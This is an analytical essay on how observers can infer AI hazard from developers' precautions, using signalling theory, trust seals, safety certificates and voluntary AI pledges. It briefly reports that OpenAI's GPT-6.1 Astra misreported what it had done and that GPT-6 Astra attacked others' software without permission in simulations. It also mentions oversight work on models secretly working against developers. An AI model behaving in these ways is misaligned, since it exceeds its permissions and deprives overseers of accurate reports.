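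The stated reasons matter because they point to different hazards. The August pause is evidence that OpenAI's models were becoming capable of serious attacks. The September pause is mostly evidence about OpenAI's network, and a less capable lab with the same gap might never have noticed it. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence about how that model behaved, but weak evidence about whether other OpenAI models behave the same way. The UK institute has some independent evidence about one of those models, GPT-6 Astra, which in simulations was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to attack other organisations' software without permission.

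OpenAI took three precautions in two months while it was also changing its threshold for taking them. In August it said that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes stricter requirements that slow its releases. In the example, a developer that lowers its threshold from 8 to 3 acts on 70% of its systems instead of 20%, even if the systems are no more dangerous than before. An observer who only counts precautions therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's systems were rapidly becoming more dangerous or its threshold had fallen.

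How alarming a precaution should be also depends on what the observer already thinks of the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general accused it of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Somebody who accepts that description should find the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra more alarming than somebody who thinks OpenAI is careful, because a company that puts growth first would hold back a model only if the problem was serious. Company safety grades might help settle which description is right.

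*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, until at least January 2027. The model doesn't exist yet, so this latest delay can't be a reaction to its test results. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", and over 100 staff are moving to safety work.

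Amodei says that no safety incident caused Anthropic's six-week delay. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided its next generation of models needed better safeguards than it had. That decision is evidence of what Anthropic expects from those models and of a stricter standard, but not of any measured hazard. Smaller experiments are continuing, so the delay costs less than a complete stop would. Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion in a share sale eleven days before the announcement, which makes the delay easier to afford.

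### Is withholding a model just marketing?

Recalling a car for faulty brakes embarrasses the carmaker, but withholding a model because it is too good at hacking also tells customers and investors that the developer has built something very powerful. Critics of Anthropic's decision on Mythos think sending that message was the purpose, or at least a large part of it.

Suppose that, in the example, the publicity from withholding a system is worth 5 points of hazard to the reluctant developer. It will then withhold systems with a hazard of 3 or more, instead of 8 or more, and an observer who sees it withhold one can infer an average hazard of 6.5 instead of 9. If the publicity is worth 8 points or more, the developer withholds every system it builds, and the observer learns nothing from the decision.

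The critics also doubt the evidence that Anthropic published. The AI and security expert Heidy Khlaaf objected that Anthropic gave no error rates for its claims, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended her critique in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*. Error rates matter because a tool that reports 5,000 flaws is formidable if 4,500 of them are real, but mostly wastes reviewers' time if only 50 are.

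Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* points out that Anthropic extrapolated this figure from 198 reports that people had reviewed by hand. The reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in about 90% of them. A sample of 198 is large enough to estimate the rate of agreement. If Anthropic chose the reports at random, the true rate is probably between 86% and 94%. It is less clear whether the choice was random, and whether agreement about severity shows how many false alarms the model raised. Outsiders couldn't check, because 99% of the flaws had no fix yet and Anthropic kept the details of most of them secret.

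Martin told Scientific American that organisations rarely lose money by predicting disaster. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, called the announcement a PR success and said that many colleagues thought the model was roughly what they had expected. He added that security companies and heads of corporate security have their own reasons to stress the worst case, so their alarm isn't fully independent confirmation.

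Stratechery extends the charge beyond a single announcement. When Anthropic released Fable, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days, even for businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. It said it needed the data to catch attempts to get around the guardrails. It also planned to make Fable secretly worse at helping people build rival frontier models, on the grounds that such help could speed up less careful developers. After criticism, it agreed to tell users when this happened and to pass their requests to an older model. Both measures had a safety reason and could also help Anthropic's business. Stratechery thinks the company sincerely believes its reasons. That doesn't help an observer much in judging the hazard, because even a sincere company will take precautions at lower levels of hazard when they are also profitable.

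The best reply to the critics is that outsiders could check some of the flaws. The ones in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD were in public code, and Anthropic would have been embarrassed within days if they had not been real. Programmers outside the company had also noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, said that AI-written security reports had recently gone from obviously wrong to useful, although he was talking about AI tools in general, not Mythos.

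Anthropic's lost sales and its spending, which defenders also cite, are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model, Mythos, offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. But free use costs Anthropic less than the list price, and partners who use up their credits then pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. Computing power was also scarce, so selling Mythos to everyone might partly have displaced sales of other models. And the lost revenue doesn't meet Spence's condition, just as it didn't with the first Claude.

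The public flaws are therefore much better evidence of Mythos's hacking ability than the decision to withhold it, because they would show that ability even if Anthropic had withheld the model purely for publicity. For the same reason, they can't show that Anthropic acted out of care. Willison thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but that the caution was probably justified in this case.

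The marketing charge fits GPT-6.1 Astra much less well. Few customers want an agent that misreports what it has done, so OpenAI had little to gain from publicizing the fault. It may still have wanted to impress regulators, but a developer is more credible when its reason for a precaution is unflattering than when that reason also promotes its product.

### Why rivals may not believe a warning

Other developers have even more reason than the public to be suspicious. If one lab says it has found a serious danger and asks the others to slow down, they may wonder whether it is exaggerating to catch up or stay ahead. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, studies this problem. In the model, two competing labs each have a private system that warns them of danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether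 to show its evidence to the other.

One result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which both labs set their thresholds too high because neither wants to lose its place in the race, and then fail to act together even when the warnings are compelling. In the earlier example, a race like this would turn careful developers into reluctant ones. Their inaction would become less reassuring, since the average hazard of the systems they did nothing about would rise from 1.5 to 4.

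The other main result is that a lab can undermine trust in everything it shares if it discloses only the evidence that makes a warning look more severe. Suppose a lab runs three tests, each equally likely to give any score from 0 to 10, and publishes only the highest, most alarming score. The published score will average 7.5, even though the average test gives 5. With nine tests, the published score will average 9. A rival that doesn't know how many tests the lab ran should therefore discount the result heavily, and it may discount an honest warning just as much.

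The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence. AI companies are some way from this. OpenAI has proposed that shared limits on AI capabilities should be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its models' progress on it. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories.

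OpenAI similarly says that its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. The burden continues after training resumes, because OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Rivals can't easily confirm these burdens either.

If rivals trusted outside evaluators, they would no longer have to trust OpenAI. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) deep access to its models and internal systems. Apollo, for instance, will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The agreements are only modest evidence of care, since OpenAI signed them under political pressure and had already promised the White House independent assessments.

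### Why courts sometimes ignore the inference

In American law, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars one version of this inference. It covers measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely. If a railway puts up a gate at a crossing after a train hits a car, the driver's lawyers can't use the gate to prove that the railway was negligent or that the crossing needed a warning sign. In a product case, a plaintiff can't use a later improvement to prove that the original design was defective.

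The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it in 1972. The first was that the evidence is weak, because a railway might add a gate after an accident that was entirely the driver's fault. The second, which the committee found more persuasive, was that people would be less likely to take safety measures if those measures could be used against them.

This second reason holds even when the inference is correct. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 4 and would save it 6 in future accidents, so the developer wants to buy it. If buying it also helped victims of a past accident win an extra 3 in damages, the total cost would rise to 7, and the developer would do better without the safeguard. Allowing the court to draw this correct inference could therefore lead to more accidents. The effect may often be small, though, because a firm that leaves a known fault unfixed risks paying even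 more for the next accident.

The rule has limits that matter for AI developers. A court can admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies that it was. The rule also doesn't protect measures that a firm took before the injury. If a developer delayed a model for safety reasons and the model caused harm after its release, victims who sued could cite the delay as proof that the developer knew about the danger. State courts have their own versions of the rule. California's might matter in the state's case against OpenAI if prosecutors tried to use the company's new safeguards as proof that the old ones were negligent.

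Outside court, observers are free to treat a precaution as a sign of danger. An insurer that raised a developer's premium after every pause would give the developer a reason not to pause, which is the effect Rule 407 was written to avoid. The insurer could reduce this problem by testing the systems itself and basing the premium on the hazard it found, whether or not the developer had paused.

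## Who joins voluntary safety schemes

The delays and pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were individual decisions, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Voluntary schemes such as certificates, seals and codes of conduct have many members, and some have existed for decades, so researchers can compare how many things went wrong among members and non-members. Members turned out to be safer than other firms in some schemes and more dangerous in others.

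### Trust seals on websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine, two organisations that certified how sites treated visitors' personal data. Edelman, who derived the condition under which adoption is good news, also tested whether these seals met it, using a sample of about 529,000 of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large American internet provider.

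Edelman judged which sites deserved trust by using ratings from SiteAdvisor, where he sat on the advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to each site with a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware.

| Seal | Certified sites in the sample | Untrustworthy certified sites | Untrustworthy share of all other sites |
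|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Fifty of TRUSTe's members were untrustworthy, compared with the 23 or so expected if they had been like other sites. The gap remained after Edelman accounted for each site's popularity and type. It shrank but did not disappear when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which tested whether certified sites failed more often because they were more complex and gave SiteAdvisor more features to test.

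Even so, almost 95% of TRUSTe's members were trustworthy. A visitor who saw the seal should have roughly doubled their estimate of the risk but still expected the site to be honest.

BBBOnLine's members did better than average, but the evidence for this is weak. If they had been untrustworthy at the same rate as other sites, about seven of the 287 would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. The evidence that they did better than TRUSTe's members is much stronger.

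The two organisations charged similar maximum fees, $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine, so price probably doesn't explain the difference. But BBBOnLine accepted only members of a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' own reports about themselves. BBBOnLine's strictness also kept it small. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog, and later closed the programme to new applicants. The Better Business Bureau's other seal had looser checks and about 50,000 members, whom Edelman found somewhat less trustworthy.

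### Why a bad seal can survive

If everybody had known that TRUSTe's members were worse than average, the seal would have driven visitors away and no site would have paid for it. One of Edelman's two explanations for why sites kept paying is that some users learn slowly and judge a seal by its past members. TRUSTe's founders were reputable companies that wanted an alternative to government regulation of online privacy, and their good name made the seal valuable to the less reputable sites that joined later.

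TRUSTe's old membership lists fit this explanation. None of the 28 sites listed in January 1998 counted as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 listed in January 2006. However, Edelman judged past members by their recent behaviour, so a site that misbehaved in 1998 and then closed couldn't fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The early members may therefore look better than they were.

The other explanation is that some users never learn. Suppose a site pays $8,000 a year for a seal and earns $20 from each person who signs up. The seal pays for itself if 400 people a year sign up because of it, however many others ignore it.

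TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. That objection has some force, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman's figures therefore show that the seal was a poor guide for visitors who took it as a general sign of good conduct, but not that members broke TRUSTe's rules.

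TRUSTe's 12% failure rate is a weaker defence. Suppose 17 of every 100 applicants were untrustworthy and TRUSTe rejected 12 of them and no honest sites. Five of the remaining 88, or 5.7%, would still be untrustworthy, more than twice the rate among other websites. A certifier can reject many bad applicants and still have worse members than average if bad firms are especially keen to apply.

In a comment under the reply, Carolyn Hodge wrote on TRUSTe's behalf that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies, while TRUSTe's was to make companies change. A certifier that attracts bad sites and improves them could be useful even if its members remain worse than average. Edelman measured sites only after they had joined, so his data can't show whether they had improved.

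But some members had clearly not improved enough. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* gives the example of Maxmoolah, a site that offered "free" gifts. Signing up led to 485 emails a week, and the site had held TRUSTe's certificate for more than 13 months. TRUSTe pointed out that Maxmoolah was no longer a member.

### Workplace safety certificates

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for its successor, ISO 45001. It specified which procedures employers should have but didn't set a maximum number of injuries, so an employer could meet the standard and still have a dangerous workplace.

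Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) found in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* that the standard they studied attracted sites that already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable sites. They combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The study covered roughly 300 certified sites, according to *Prioritizing people* by BSI, a company that sells such certificates.

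To estimate the effect of certification, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in the two groups. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. A certificate therefore indicated a safer site both because safer sites joined and because they became safer after joining.

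The results from Spain are less encouraging. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analysed a government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that certified firms had fewer minor and serious accidents, but neither difference was statistically significant. Certified firms did much worse on fatal accidents, and that difference was significant. The researchers conclude that certification is only loosely related to better safety. They also found that certificates were more common in sectors with more accidents.

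The certified firms' high fatal accident rate may reflect only a few deaths. The figures are averages of each firm's rate, so one death at a firm with ten employees counts as 100 deaths per 1,000 employees. Eleven such deaths among the 1,898 certified firms would produce about their average of 0.59.

### Why the American and Spanish results differ

One likely reason is that the two studies made different comparisons. Viswanathan and colleagues compared certified sites with similar uncertified ones, while the Spanish table compares all certified firms with all other firms, regardless of sector. Both results can be true of the same certificate. Suppose there are 100 building firms and 100 office firms, all the same size, and certified firms have 20% fewer accidents than uncertified firms in the same sector.

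| Sector | Certified firms | Their accidents per 1,000 workers | Uncertified firms | Their accidents per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 60 | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| Offices | 20 | 8 | 80 | 10 |
| Both together | 80 | 62 | 120 | 40 |

Certified firms have 55% more accidents overall than uncertified ones because most certified firms are builders. Someone who knows only that a firm is certified should therefore expect more accidents than average, but someone who also knows that it is a builder should expect fewer than at other builders. Anyone assessing AI deployers should likewise compare a certified firm with others that use AI for the same work.

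Pressure from outsiders can produce the pattern in the bottom row. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite research in which companies named a better corporate image as one of their main reasons for adopting a certified safety system. Firms with bad records may attract the most scrutiny and so have the most to gain from looking responsible. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also cite similar environmental findings, in which firms in Europe's more polluting sectors were six times as likely to take up an official environmental management scheme. If customers demand a certificate only in dangerous industries, the certificate mainly shows which industry a firm is in.

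The American results may also be too favourable to the standard as a whole, because the data came from some of the world's largest certification bodies and smaller ones may be less strict. The studies measured accidents differently. The Spanish survey relied on interviews with managers, though the interviewers checked some answers against other records.

The American study is better evidence on whether certification itself reduces injuries, because it followed sites over time. But it can't rule out every other explanation. For example, if sites often sought certification just after hiring a manager who cared about safety, the manager might deserve some of the credit.

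Smaller studies have had mixed results. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues describe a study of six companies in Iran that found no significant effect, and a study of 37 companies in Croatia that found fewer accidents and deaths.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The main American chemical trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but the programme had no explicit penalties for breaking them.

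In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used toxic emissions data to compare members of the Responsible Care programme with other chemical firms. Heavier polluters were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. In the American results for OHSAS 18001, by contrast, safer sites joined and then improved more than others.

Heavy polluters had good reason to join. The public often blames a whole industry for one company's accident, and the largest polluters are likely to get the most attention afterwards. Membership let them share in the programme's reputation, and without penalties they could do so while changing little. Members' slower improvement suggests that a promise to improve, without any penalty for breaking it, is a poor guide to what a firm will do. It doesn't prove that joining made firms worse, since members may have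 faced other obstacles to cutting emissions.

### When joining is good news

The most obvious safeguard is to check applicants before they join. How strict the check must be depends on who applies. If risky firms are twice as likely as safe ones to apply, and every safe applicant passes, the check must reject more than half of the risky applicants before membership is evidence that a firm is safe. TRUSTe's check was not nearly strict enough. It certified 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites in Edelman's sample and 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. It would have had to reject about 28 of the 50 untrustworthy sites it accepted just to make its seal neutral evidence.

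The threat of expulsion can deter risky firms from applying at all, and expulsion itself removes those that slip through. A dishonest site has a reason to join if

gain from the seal > fee + chance of expulsion × loss from expulsion

Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. Since TRUSTe had well over 1,000 certified sites for most of that time, a typical site's chance of losing the seal in any year was about 0.02%. Even if losing the seal would have cost a dishonest site $1 million, the expected cost was about $200 a year, far less than the maximum fee.

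Expulsion also has to come soon enough to matter. TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet in 2004 after users complained, and cleared it. TRUSTe later expelled the company, which had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

Part of the problem was that TRUSTe earned a fee for each certificate it issued and nothing for refusing one. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints about its members and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes, or requiring them to publish the complaints they receive.

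Joining is also better evidence when it is more difficult or expensive for bad performers, as in Spence's model. A requirement to have working safety procedures probably has this effect, but a flat fee does not. This may partly explain why OHSAS 18001 attracted safer sites in the United States, even though it set no limit on injuries.

These few schemes can't show which of the three features matters most. BBBOnLine, for example, differed from TRUSTe both in its checks and in requiring a good complaints record, which a badly run firm would struggle to keep.

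### Who signed the AI commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised, among other things, to publish frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks. In July 2025, the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

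The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records which of nine large developers signed each document. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also had a panel of experts grade the companies. The table gives each company's grade for current harms and its overall score, from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Seoul commitments | EU code |
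|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | Signed, framework published | Declined |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | Signed, no framework | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | Not signed | No public position |
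| xAI | 0.65 | F | Signed, framework published | Signed safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | Not signed | No public position |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Signed, no framework | Signed |

The seven companies that signed in Seoul have an average score of 1.4, compared with 0.7 for the two that didn't. But the five signatories that kept their promise to publish a framework average 1.8, while the two that published nothing average 0.6. In this small group, whether a company kept its promise is more informative than whether it signed.

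Even that comparison is partly circular, because companies earn credit in the index for signing the commitments and having a framework. The grades for current harms avoid most of this problem, since they depend mainly on safety tests, safeguards and known incidents. Signatories average 1.3 on those grades and non-signatories 1.2, but with only two non-signatories, such a small difference means very little.

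Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to developers whether or not they sign, and those that don't must show in some other way that they comply. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits appeal to careful and careless developers alike.

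Meta refused to sign the code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path with AI (Kroet, 2025). Yet Meta's overall score is four times that of Mistral, which signed the whole code, so the refusal may reveal more about Meta's view of European regulation than about its safety work. The silence of the three Chinese companies is also hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese regulators shape companies' behaviour through laws, technical standards and drafts of future rules, which may leave companies less reason to make voluntary promises.

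The code's membership has also changed. Kroet reported about 26 initial signatories in August 2025, while the Commission's list later had 21, plus xAI for the safety chapter. The list doesn't include reasons for departures, so observers can't tell from it whether a company left by choice.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to request documents, test general-purpose models, demand corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Enforcement may make developers safer, but it doesn't necessarily make a signature more informative, because the AI Office can also investigate developers that didn't sign.

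### A newer pledge at the White House

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a safety accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control in the accord: monitoring of models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all.

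The accord could reduce risk considerably if companies carry it out well, but it is a weak signal. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it sets no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Trump called it "morally binding". By contrast, Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) notes that the same companies risk fines of up to 3% of their global turnover if they break EU rules.

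Anthropic and xAI signed the same text despite having very different scores in the index, so an observer can't tell from the signatures which of them is more careful. The auditors' reports might show this, if the companies publish them and don't simply hire the most lenient auditor. TRUSTe's history is a reason for concern, because the sites it certified also paid it to judge them. AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, at least requires an outside examination before a company can join.

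### What companies did after signing

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the 2023 White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the 16 signatories using evidence they had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The two groups had a similar amount of time to act, so the study suggests that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledges better. But six of the first seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average.

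Signing early may therefore have had little to do with the high scores. The six forum members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of them very large companies with plenty of staff to write and publish safety documents. The forum had also published guidance that could help its members keep their promises. An observer with these data can't separate the effects of care, wealth and forum membership.

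The study also has no comparison group, because it scored only companies that had signed. Signing might have been a useful sign of better conduct if non-signatories would have scored 20%, but not if they would have scored 53% too. Even if non-signatories would have scored lower, the signatories might have done the same things without the pledges.

Some scores are weak evidence of safety. Every company got credit for describing what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio, but many got them because they had no models that make images or audio.

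By contrast, eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model. A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. A company might have good security but keep the details secret, partly to avoid weakening it. The study recommends that future pledges require companies to report what they did, for example six months after signing, in a form outsiders can verify.

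### What a safety grade measures

The AI Safety Index is broader than the White House pledges. Its Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven independent experts, each working in their own areas of expertise, assessed evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

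Most of the indicators concern practices and disclosure, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, lets outsiders test its models before release, protects whistleblowers and publishes its rules for how a model should behave. Companies even get credit for answering the institute's own survey. These practices are reasonable evidence of care, but a careful company that publishes little may get a lower grade than it deserves.

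The institute accepts much of this. It can't verify individual company claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and often can't distinguish poor safety work from poor transparency. It also acknowledges that the index may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document.

The grades for current harms come closest to measuring results, because they include safety benchmarks and real incidents. Reviewers considered, for example, lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots. But the index doesn't estimate the total harm each company has caused, or the harm its precautions have prevented. It also doesn't adjust harm for how much people use each company's products. A company with 100 times as many users as another may have far more incidents even if its product is safer for each user.

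A grade is a particularly poor measure of underlying risk. Anthropic has the highest grade, but it built Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. DeepSeek got a failing grade, but it had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose the companies. The company with the better practices may therefore have the more dangerous system, and the grades can't show whether its practices make up for the added danger.

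The grades are relevant to the dispute about whether OpenAI puts growth ahead of safety, but they don't settle it. OpenAI came second overall and first for risk assessment, which suggests it takes more precautions than most of its rivals. The reviewers also found that its public statements on safety didn't match its commercial conduct and stance on legislation, and they criticised its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisers. An observer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI is more careful than most large developers but not careful enough.

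### Weakened promises to pause

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems approached dangerous limits. Anthropic had replaced its commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival doesn't apply similar ones. Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments made in earlier versions of its framework.

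These four companies have the four highest scores in the index. A company can weaken a promise only if it has made one, and Mistral and DeepSeek have no published safety framework to weaken. Counting broken or diluted promises without counting how many each company made would therefore wrongly favour companies that never promised anything.

A developer can expect to lose much less from a pledge to pause if the pledge applies only when its competitors pause too. Suppose that a developer would lose 100 by pausing and that there is a 30% chance its pledge will require a pause. If it intends to keep its word, its expected loss from an unconditional pledge is 30. If the pledge applies only when rivals also pause, and there is a 10% chance that they will, the expected loss falls to 3. A careless developer that would gain 10 in reputation from either pledge would make the conditional one but not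 the unconditional one. A careful developer might make either, because it also cares about the harm that a pause would prevent.

A developer that cares a great deal about harm could reasonably prefer a conditional pledge, because if it pauses and its customers move to a less careful rival, the pause may prevent little harm or even increase it. But a developer that cares very little could prefer the same pledge because it is less demanding, and an outsider can't tell the two apart from the wording. Several of the index's reviewers were less sympathetic, and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

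Companies can also do more than their pledges require. After the index appeared, OpenAI paused twice, in August and September 2026, without waiting for its rivals to stop too. Although both pauses were short, they are better evidence of its willingness to stop than the wording of its framework. A longer pause while rivals were catching up would be a harder test.

The four highest-scoring companies have all weakened their promises, so an unconditional pledge would now distinguish a developer more clearly than it did when several of them had one. The pledge would be most convincing if the developer couldn't quietly rewrite it later, for instance because it had agreed to pay an independent body a large penalty for doing so.

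## How hidden differences between firms defeat the inference

As the OHSAS 18001 example showed, builders with a safety certificate can have more accidents than offices without one. An observer can look up a firm's industry and compare builders with builders, but other differences are harder to look up. Two deployers of the same size in the same industry may use the same AI agent, but one may let it approve payments that the other always checks by hand. If the first is more likely to buy a safeguard, comparing firms with and without the safeguard partly means comparing two ways of using the agent.

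Economists call this problem *selection on unobservables*. It arises when a hidden trait affects both adoption and harm among firms that look alike in every way the observer can measure. A chief executive's fondness for certificates affects adoption, but it causes no bias if it is unrelated to accidents. A trait that affects accidents but not adoption also causes no bias, according to *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025), although measuring it can make an estimate more precise.

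### The omitted-variable formula

The gap in harm between adopters and similar-looking non-adopters mixes the effect of the measure with the effect of whatever the observer has left out. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, sets out the standard formula for the mixture:

τ_res = τ + γ × θ

Here τ_res is the gap that the observer finds, and τ is the gap that would remain if the observer could also account for the hidden trait. If no other trait is missing, τ is the effect of the measure. γ is the extra harm that goes with the trait among firms that made the same choice about the measure, and θ is how much more of the trait adopters have than non-adopters. The bias is γ × θ.

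Researchers can't calculate the bias without measuring the missing trait, but they can often work out its sign from whether the trait makes harm and adoption of the safety measure more or less likely. *Exposure*, meaning how much damage a firm's use of AI could do, makes both more likely, so the bias is positive and a useful measure looks worse than it is. Care makes adoption more likely but harm less likely, so the bias is negative and the measure looks better than it is.

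| Hidden trait | Link to harm (γ) | Link to adoption (θ) | Bias (γ × θ) | How a useful measure looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | + | + | + | Worse than it is |
| Care | − | + | − | Better than it is |
| Few assets to lose | + | − | − | Better than it is |
| Unseen precautions that replace the measure | − | − | + | Worse than it is |

If exposure is the only plausible hidden difference between firms, an observer who finds fewer incidents among adopters can be confident that the measure reduces incidents by at least the size of that gap. If care is the only one, the measure reduces them by at most that much. But firms usually differ in both, so the two biases combine and can cancel out, much as hidden risk and hidden caution did among buyers of long-term care insurance.

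### One hundred deployers

Suppose 50 deployers use AI for work in which 40% of firms would have an incident each year without a safeguard, and another 50 use it for work in which 10% would. The safeguard halves the risk in both groups. Firms in the first group have more reason to adopt it, so 80% of them do, compared with 20% of the second group.

| Deployers | Adopters | Incidents among adopters | Non-adopters | Incidents among non-adopters |
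|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 40 | 8 (20%) | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Less exposed | 10 | 0.5 (5%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| All | 50 | 8.5 (17%) | 50 | 8 (16%) |

Adopters do better than non-adopters within each group but slightly worse overall, as with the builders and offices. Someone who couldn't tell the two groups of deployers apart would see only the bottom row and might conclude that the safeguard was useless.

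The formula accounts for the whole gap. The safeguard lowers the incident rate by 20 percentage points in the more exposed group and 5 points in the other, an average of 12.5. Being more exposed adds 30 points for firms without the safeguard and 15 for firms with it, an average of 22.5. And 80% of adopters are more exposed, compared with 20% of non-adopters, a difference of 0.6. So

−12.5 + 22.5 × 0.6 = −12.5 + 13.5 = +1

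If the adoption rates were reversed, perhaps because the less exposed firms were also more careful, the bias would be −13.5 points. Adopters would have an incident rate of 8% and non-adopters 34%, a gap of 26 points, which is about twice the safeguard's true effect.

An observer would also see rates of roughly 17% and 16% if the safeguard did nothing and firms adopted it at random. Observing more deployers of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because a larger sample would only measure the same two rates more precisely. The observer needs to know something about exposure, or about why firms adopted the safeguard.

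### Buying protection after an incident

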